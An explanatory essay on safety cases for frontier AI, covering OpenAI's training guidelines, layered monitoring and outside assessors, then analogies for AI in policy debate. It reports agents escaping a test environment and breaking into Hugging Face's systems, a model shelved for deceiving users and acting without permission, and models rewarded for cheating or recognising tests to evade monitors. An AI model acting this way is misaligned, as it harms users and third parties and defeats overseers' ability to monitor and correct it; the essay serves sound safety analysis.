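Some industries require a safety case, not just a list of passed tests. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988.

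The easiest argument for trusting an AI model is that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. This requires very little understanding of the network, because nobody has to know what a model would try to do if it couldn't do serious harm anyway. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, once considered this argument enough to rule out risks such as irreversible loss of human control from the models that existed then. But the argument gets weaker as models improve. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported early evidence that its model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability.

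A developer then has to argue that a model wouldn't cause harm, or that it couldn't get past the safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Its guidelines, which The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* summarises, ask developers to:

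- clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and penalise models that try it
- track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds that block a run
- hide a model's written reasoning from the programs that grade it
- let models attack the sealed-off computer systems that contain them, to find gaps
- keep records of the models' actions that nobody can alter
- monitor models live, alert a person to dangerous actions, and pause the run automatically

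The rule about written reasoning is meant to keep that reasoning informative. If a grader could see it and lower the score for bad plans, training might teach a model to leave those plans out of its reasoning instead of giving them up. The people monitoring the model would then lose one of their best sources of evidence.

None of these measures requires knowing a model's algorithm. Containment and monitoring could work on a network that nobody understood, much as a thick wall protects people from an engine on a test stand. OpenAI admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. The guidelines also cover only training by reward, not the model's later use.

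OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and uses several layers of protection. If each of three layers misses one dangerous action in a hundred, and the misses are independent, only one in a million gets past all three. But the misses may share a cause. Geese over New York disabled both of an airliner's engines at once, and a model that can recognise when someone is monitoring it might get past several layers because of that ability. OpenAI had a warning in July 2026, when its agents got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

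OpenAI depends most on containment during training, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment (a model's tendency to do what its developers intend). Once a model gains wider access, more depends on alignment, which is harder to check than containment.

*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* warns that safety cases may also encourage motivated reasoning, because they ask people to argue that a system is safe. This happened with the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the Nimrod's safety case had missed the danger, partly because most of the people involved already assumed the aircraft was safe.

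Outside assessors can help establish whether a model can be trusted. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo, will check four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that any reasoning behind it would be detectable. The check on internal use is especially valuable because it relies on records of real work, not only tests. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but objects that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

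Some evidence suggests that bad test results can stop a release. OpenAI shelved its model GPT-6.1 Astra after tests showed that it deceived users more than its predecessor and more often went ahead without permission. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubts that OpenAI's training guidelines would be enough but thinks that implementing them fully would be a huge improvement. The tests caught bad behaviour in this case, but they would have missed it in a model that recognised the tests and behaved well during them.

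### Comparisons in public debate

Governments hear much simpler versions of these arguments. In 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes, and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. It made the same claim in a letter to the American president, and the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and LeCun also signed the letter.

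Neel Nanda answered that "almost any researcher in machine learning should have known that this statement was false." *If Anyone Builds It* reports that Carmack later called it "clearly incorrect" and said he hadn't proofread it. Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, also admitted it wasn't true.

There is no sign that the claim influenced the committee. According to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024), the committee told the government to focus less on a narrow view of AI safety and more on opportunities and near-term risks, but its stated reason was that Britain might otherwise fall behind its competitors. It also warned that large companies might gain too much influence over the rules.

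An accurate description can mislead people. Calling a chatbot "just software" is accurate, but it may make a listener think of a payroll program, in which a programmer can find the faulty line and correct it. A minister with that picture in mind might accept a supplier's guarantee that nobody can support. *Against LLM Reductionism* similarly objects to calling language models pattern matchers or look-up tables. The mistake could do serious harm because, as Wiblin points out, AI may soon advise on major government decisions and operate military equipment, and nobody can tell which models should be given that authority.

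Guest and colleagues worry that saying nobody understands AI helps companies sell their products as something mysterious. It can also help companies avoid blame. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. When he took the airline to a tribunal, Air Canada argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, the tribunal rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay, without needing to know how the chatbot worked.

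Different comparisons also suggest different laws. If AI is like a medicine, it seems natural to require approval before anyone sells it. A Lawfare discussion compared a trained model to a horse that stops for reasons its rider can't discover. That comparison suggests liability for damage instead, because people have long kept horses without a regulator's approval, and the law often makes them pay for damage their horses cause.

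Matthijs Maas reviewed 55 analogies for AI in a 2023 report for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group. He describes how analogies can affect a technology at every stage, from early research to court rulings, and gives cases where the choice of analogy changed how governments regulated the internet. He warns lawmakers against adopting an analogy without examining it.

The evidence that metaphors change the public's opinions is mixed. In 2011, Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky reported that people who read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to favour stricter enforcement than people who read about it as a "virus". Gerard Steen and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014 with some changes and found no such effect. Courts may be more susceptible, because when there is no law written for AI, a judge often has to decide which existing legal category it fits.
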